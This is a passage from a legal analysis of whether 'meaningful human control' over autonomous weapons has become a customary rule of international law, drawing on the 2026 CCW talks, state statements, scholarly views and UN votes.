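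Whether the launch is acceptable then depends on whether limits set nine hours earlier are still enough when a school bus stops beside the radar. Norway would say that the duty of constant care may require someone to look again and be able to act. Israel would say that people exercised their judgment when they set the limits. Both delegations joined the consensus, and the reported measures do not resolve this disagreement.

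At least for a state that treats the measures as required, the text would prohibit a munition launched with no limit on area or time, and one that widened its own search when it found no radar. The second prohibition is specific to autonomous weapons, because an artillery shell cannot change its own mission, and it goes beyond the 2019 principle on human-machine interaction. By contrast, the three measures that the United States considers always necessary would apply in much the same way to a bomb dropped by a pilot. Belgium had warned against this outcome, a set of paragraphs that merely restated IHL.

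### The mandate of November 2026

The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and formally endorsed the group's elements, but the parties disagreed about what to do with them. The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029, and argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol, a binding addition to the treaty, in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, sought a compromise. He suggested a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of negotiation each year (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

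Nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban, according to the Swissinfo report that Ziegler reproduced, but the conference could decide only by consensus. The parties extended the group's work until 2028, at ten days a year. The new mandate calls for the instrument itself and not only its elements, again without prejudging its nature, and the decision does not use the word "negotiate". Switzerland's foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, called the decision a significant step forward, while the campaign Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator.

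The group must also consider whether states need to codify or develop IHL for these weapons. It must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group meets next on 1 March 2027. Because it works by consensus, any party that prefers a non-binding text can block a recommendation for a protocol.

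## Whether disagreement over meaning prevents a customary rule

The argument that vagueness has kept a customary rule from forming has three premises:

- Custom requires states to converge on one standard, because conduct can be consistent only with something definite.
- States have converged on words such as "human control", but not on a standard.
- Some states chose their words to avoid a particular standard, as Israel did when it backed "control and human judgment" because the older order suggested continuous supervision.

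If all three hold, nearly all states support the phrase "human control" without agreeing on what it means. Crootof supplied much of the evidence for this argument, although she did not draw its conclusion. In her view, states often find it easier to accept a vague principle first and work out its meaning later. They can all endorse a right to life, for example, while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. She cited a report that an American delegate implied in 2014 that autonomous weapons would of course be under human control, since people program them. At the 2015 expert meeting, several states called the concept too vague and subjective. The chair's report of that meeting also includes the view that meaningful human control might be useful as policy but not as a legal criterion, because it could make targeting law more ambiguous.

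Definitions of "meaningful human control" have tended to shift the disagreement to the words they use. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, required a commander to have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a means of aborting the attack quickly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked for informed decisions, sufficient information, and proper testing and training. Crootof expected states using the think tank's definition to argue about what "informed" and "sufficient" meant.

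### Open standards in customary law

A customary rule does not need a measurable threshold, however. The proportionality rule is customary as well as written into treaties, yet it does not specify how many civilian deaths would be excessive in an attack on a bridge, for example. Crootof pointed to two similarly imprecise rules, which prohibit weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. When campaigners argued that anti-personnel landmines were already unlawful because they were inherently indiscriminate, the United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not indiscriminate. Both sides accepted the rule but disagreed about whether it covered a particular weapon. Crootof thought that a ban on weapons incapable of meaningful control could work in the same way, with states giving it content as they reviewed the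 legality of new weapons.

Due diligence, the duty to take reasonable care that activities on a state's territory do not harm other states, is just as open-ended. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the International Court of Justice held that general international law requires a state to assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that risks significant harm across a border. The Court added that general international law does not specify the scope and content of the assessment, and left each state to determine them. Russia's position on human control is similar, since it accepts the principle and leaves the methods to each state.

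But proportionality and human control are vague in different ways. Everyone who applies proportionality asks whether the expected civilian harm was excessive, even though their answers differ. States have not agreed on what to ask about human control. Crootof noted that a person might have to control the whole weapon, only its targeting functions, or each attack. That person might be the commander who sets the rules of engagement, the one who orders the strike, or the operator who carries it out. The Court in *Pulp Mills* left the content of the assessment open, but it fixed what triggers the duty and required the assessment to come before the project starts.

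Vagueness does not always prevent a customary rule from forming. But for human control to be an open standard like proportionality, states would have to agree at least on what people must control and when.

### A minimum that states share

Disagreement about the rest of a rule would matter less if every state accepted some minimum, but the minimum that states presumably share excludes nothing. The least demanding of the three readings that Crootof imagined requires only that a person wrote the program, and states that insist on approval or a veto presumably accept that too. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's law blog that does not represent the ICRC's official position, explains that people write the software that determines everything an autonomous weapon does, malfunctions aside. Autonomous control is therefore already human control, whether or not anyone can watch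 or intervene, so no state could break a rule that required only a human programmer.

The debate in Geneva in September 2026 suggests a somewhat higher minimum. According to the United Nations transcript, Canada described judgment as the human role in determining what must be done so that the anticipated effects of an attack comply with IHL. It accepted that control could be direct or indirect, before or during the attack. Singapore, which rejected constant control, wanted to keep the word "anticipated" because IHL requires foresight, not perfect prediction. Britain wanted the text to explain that measures of control give effect to human legal judgments. These delegations seem to agree that people must judge the likely effects of an attack before they use force, and must take measures to give effect to that judgment.

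A state would breach this minimum by launching a weapon whose effects nobody could foresee, or by leaving the machine to decide whether the law allowed an attack. The minimum is also consistent with the point that states choose their words deliberately. Israel's objection to wording that suggested continuous supervision is good evidence that it does not accept continuous supervision as law, but not that it rejects a duty to judge the effects beforehand. The weakness of the proposed minimum is that IHL appears to require all of it already, so it may not be a new customary rule.

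### Existing law as the source of content

Some writers look for the meaning of human control in existing law instead of in what states have said about the phrase. One of them, the international lawyer Thompson Chengeta, claims less about custom than talk of an emerging norm suggests. The title of Chengeta (2017), *Defining the Emerging Notion of "Meaningful Human Control" in Weapon Systems*, refers to a notion rather than a norm. The philosopher Peter Asaro wrote, in a passage that Crootof quotes, that "there is already an emerging norm concerning meaningful human control". Even Asaro's claim falls short of a rule in force, because an emerging norm does not yet bind anyone.

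Chengeta set out his approach in *What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required*, posted on the European Society of International Law's website after the April 2018 session of the GGE. He acknowledged that human control "means different things to different States". He argued that human control is inherent in the law governing the use of force, and that the proper question is how much control this law requires. He did not try to derive a customary rule from what States' positions had in common.

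Chengeta reasoned that criminal responsibility depends on intention, so operators must have enough control for the weapon's use to reflect what they intended. He concluded that the machine must depend on human input in real time while it selects and attacks targets. Other people's duties follow from this. If the law requires the operator to make every targeting decision, a programmer must not build a weapon that can make those decisions itself. A state also cannot add up the small contributions of designers, manufacturers and operators and call the total sufficient, because each person has to meet the standard that applies to him.

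States' disagreement about the phrase hardly matters if this derivation works, but the step from intention to real-time input is doubtful. The law on intention determines whom a court may punish, which does not imply that someone must be punishable whenever an attack goes wrong. A guided missile with a faulty fin can hit a hospital without anyone having committed a crime. Crootof made the related point that an operator may make an informed decision to use a well-tested autonomous weapon, and it may still do something that seriously violates IHL although nobody acted wilfully. Requiring real-time input would also seem to rule out a ship's automatic missile defence, which has attracted little legal objection.

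Crootof used the same body of law to limit how much control the phrase can demand. She proposed IHL as an "interpretive floor", meaning nobody should read human control in a way that weakens distinction, proportionality or precautions. The robot arms control committee's demand for full awareness and a means of aborting every attack would fail this test. Soldiers have used weapons without a perfect view of the target since the catapult, and they cannot call back a projectile. A piloted bomber may also give a commander more human control than a precision-guided munition, but the munition may need less explosive force and endanger fewer civilians.

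The floor protects civilians from a bad definition of human control but does not supply a definition, so it would be a mistake to cite Crootof as having found the agreed minimum. She concluded that states must reject any definition that prioritizes human control even when doing so increases the risk to soldiers and civilians. A definition that endangered only soldiers would be harder to reject, because IHL rules often put soldiers at more risk, for instance by forbidding them to kill an enemy who is surrendering. A rule of human control that made some attacks more dangerous for the attacker would not conflict with IHL for that reason alone.

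Chengeta and Crootof thus start from the same law and reach nearly opposite conclusions about weapons that act without real-time human input. Existing law can give "meaningful human control" its content only if states agree on which legal requirements the phrase is meant to express.

### Control over a weapon's effects

In the last week of the Geneva talks, the ICRC agreed with Switzerland, Ireland, France and others that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. According to the United Nations transcript, it told the group that IHL requires people to control the weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack. The ICRC did not regard this as a new rule, because users of any weapon must already be able to anticipate, direct and limit what it does. It shared New Zealand's concern that compliance must extend to action and not stop at a determination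 made in advance.

This account at least settles what people must control. It also allows different answers for the same weapon. A commander may be able to foresee and limit the effects of a munition that searches for radars for nine hours over empty desert. Over a town, where people and vehicles come and go, he probably cannot foresee them for nearly as long. The ICRC conceded that the measures in the draft set no maximum area or time, but it considered all of them compulsory, with details that vary from case to case. It said they reflected existing military practice with any weapon, including autonomous ones. If that is right, it is useful evidence for the practice element of custom, although armies also limit the area and duration of an attack to save ammunition and avoid hitting their own troops.

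If the duty to control effects comes from the existing rules on attacks, a lawyer could apply those rules without the phrase "human control". Suppose a commander releases a munition with an untested target-recognition program over a city, and by luck it hits only an enemy tank. The commander had no means of directing the attack at a specific military target. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out much of the modern law on attacks, prohibits this as an indiscriminate attack. Requiring control over effects does not make the launch unlawful for a new reason, but it explains what was wrong with the launch and gives armed forces something to check before they use the weapon.

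Suppose years of testing show that a munition identifies radars and spares civilians more reliably than any human crew. A commander who can foresee and limit its effects has all the control that the ICRC's account of IHL requires. Chengeta would still require real-time human input. In this case, a separate rule of human control would forbid a launch that distinction, proportionality and precautions allow.

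In support of such a rule, the ICRC blog post mentions the dignity of the people attacked, the public conscience, and the fear that governments will go to war more readily if they need not risk their own soldiers. It suggests that states persuaded by these arguments could recognise a minimum of human involvement as a requirement separate from control. But there is little sign that states accept such a requirement as law. The ICRC's remark about Ireland is significant here because Ireland wanted a binding protocol and had proposed some of the strongest language on human judgment.

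The ICRC thinks existing law is not enough. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) backed the July draft as a basis for negotiating a treaty and asked for prohibitions "additional and complementary to existing IHL". It wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it thought that in almost any realistic battle they would pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It also wanted to restore the rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, because a bus that carried troops in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC therefore treats control over effects as existing law, but these two limits as law that states still have to make.

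### Türkiye's statement and acceptance as law

Even a definite standard becomes custom only if states accept it as law. Perhaps the clearest assertion of legal obligation came from the African Group in 2018. ESIL's post reports that the group told the GGE that human control was "a legal standard that they ought to fully abide by", not a matter of goodwill. The group added that only the substance of human control mattered, not its name. This is some evidence of opinio juris from a large regional group, though "ought to" leaves it slightly unclear whether the group meant the law as it was or as it should be. The statement also does not settle whether a person must approve, supervise or merely plan an attack.

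Türkiye put the opposite view on record on 4 September 2026, a few hours before the GGE adopted its report. According to the United Nations transcript, it was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the elements neither created new obligations nor altered existing ones. Where the text used "must", Türkiye took it to reflect duties that each state already had. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I and did not want to be bound by the treaty's rules in some other way. It therefore accepted the text as "a technical reference", without acknowledging that those passages reflected "settled rules of customary international law".

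In a separate sentence on human control, Türkiye said it understood "control and human judgment" to set no new legal standard beyond existing IHL and not to require constant direct control. Türkiye did not deny there that IHL requires some control, and its statement is compatible with the ICRC's view about effects, but it counts against any stricter rule. If such a rule began to form, Türkiye could cite the statement as an early objection, though it would have to keep objecting.

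One state's reservation cannot prevent a general rule, but Türkiye also said that qualifiers in paragraph 46(a) of the report's own recommendations supported its reading. If so, the text that everyone accepted partly reflects its caution. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes a message in which the Dutch foreign minister announced after the session that 128 states had reached consensus. In a body that works by consensus, that means only that nobody blocked the report, not that 128 governments declared its contents to be law.

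### The General Assembly votes and the *Nuclear Weapons* opinion

The UN General Assembly has a wider membership, and its resolutions on these weapons have passed by very large majorities. On 29 October 2026, Løvold reported, its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, approved a resolution by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The resolution asked the parties to the CCW to move on to negotiating "an instrument" on these weapons. Such an instrument need not be binding, and the resolution does not state that the law already requires human control.

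The previous year's resolution was no stronger on this point. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. It affirmed that international law, including IHL and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons, and asked the GGE to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiations".

Meanwhile, opposition to the resolutions has become more important. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) listed only Belarus, North Korea and Russia as voting against the 2024 resolution. Israel was among fifteen abstentions, and the United States was in neither group. By 2026, Israel and the United States had both joined the opposition. Each accepts some version of human control, so they were not voting against human control as such, but their votes make it harder to treat the series of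 resolutions as evidence of growing acceptance by the states most involved.

The International Court of Justice considered a comparable series of resolutions in its 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. In 1961 the General Assembly had declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions. Later resolutions recalled that declaration and asked states to conclude a convention banning use. The Court accepted that a series of resolutions could show opinio juris developing gradually. But several of these had passed with substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions. Although the Court called the resolutions "a clear sign of deep concern", it held that they did not establish that use was illegal. It also noted that some states still relied on nuclear deterrence, which conflicted with the emerging legal view.

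The resolutions on autonomous weapons drew much less opposition than the nuclear resolutions, with five votes against compared with twenty in 1961, when the General Assembly had far fewer members. But their content is weaker. The nuclear resolutions declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal, and the Court still did not find a customary ban. The 2025 and 2026 resolutions called for further work and negotiations, so they are not evidence that human control is already compulsory, however large the majority.

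The 1961 resolution applied general rules of customary law to nuclear weapons, and the Court further reasoned that the General Assembly could simply have referred to a specific prohibition if one had existed. Similar reasoning could count against a separate rule for autonomous weapons, since the 2025 resolution affirms that existing bodies of law apply to them. But the Court also held that IHL governed nuclear weapons, including the rule that states must never use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets. Nuclear weapons were therefore regulated even without a special rule, which favours the ICRC's account of control over effects.

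### Whether asking for a treaty implies that no rule exists

A customary rule may exist even though states are demanding a treaty. States often write down rules that they already consider binding, to make them clearer or add ways of enforcing them. In 1946, the General Assembly affirmed that genocide was a crime under international law and, in the same resolution, asked for a draft convention on it. Whether the demand is evidence against a customary rule therefore depends on why states want the treaty.

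States' reasons on human control are mixed, but support for a treaty has grown. In September 2025 Brazil told the GGE on behalf of 42 countries that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 states that supported negotiating on the basis of the group's elements. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 that backed a binding instrument at the November conference.

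Some of these states speak as though existing law already requires human control. Panama told the GGE that the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution "require a great deal of human control", and it described the work on human control as development of IHL that clarifies existing norms. Bangladesh, according to the same United Nations transcript, said that the practical measures "should establish clear obligations" and not just identify practices for states to consider. This wording suggests that Bangladesh hopes to create duties, or at least that it thinks other states can still evade them. Canada, which joined the consensus, said explicitly that the measures were not existing obligations.
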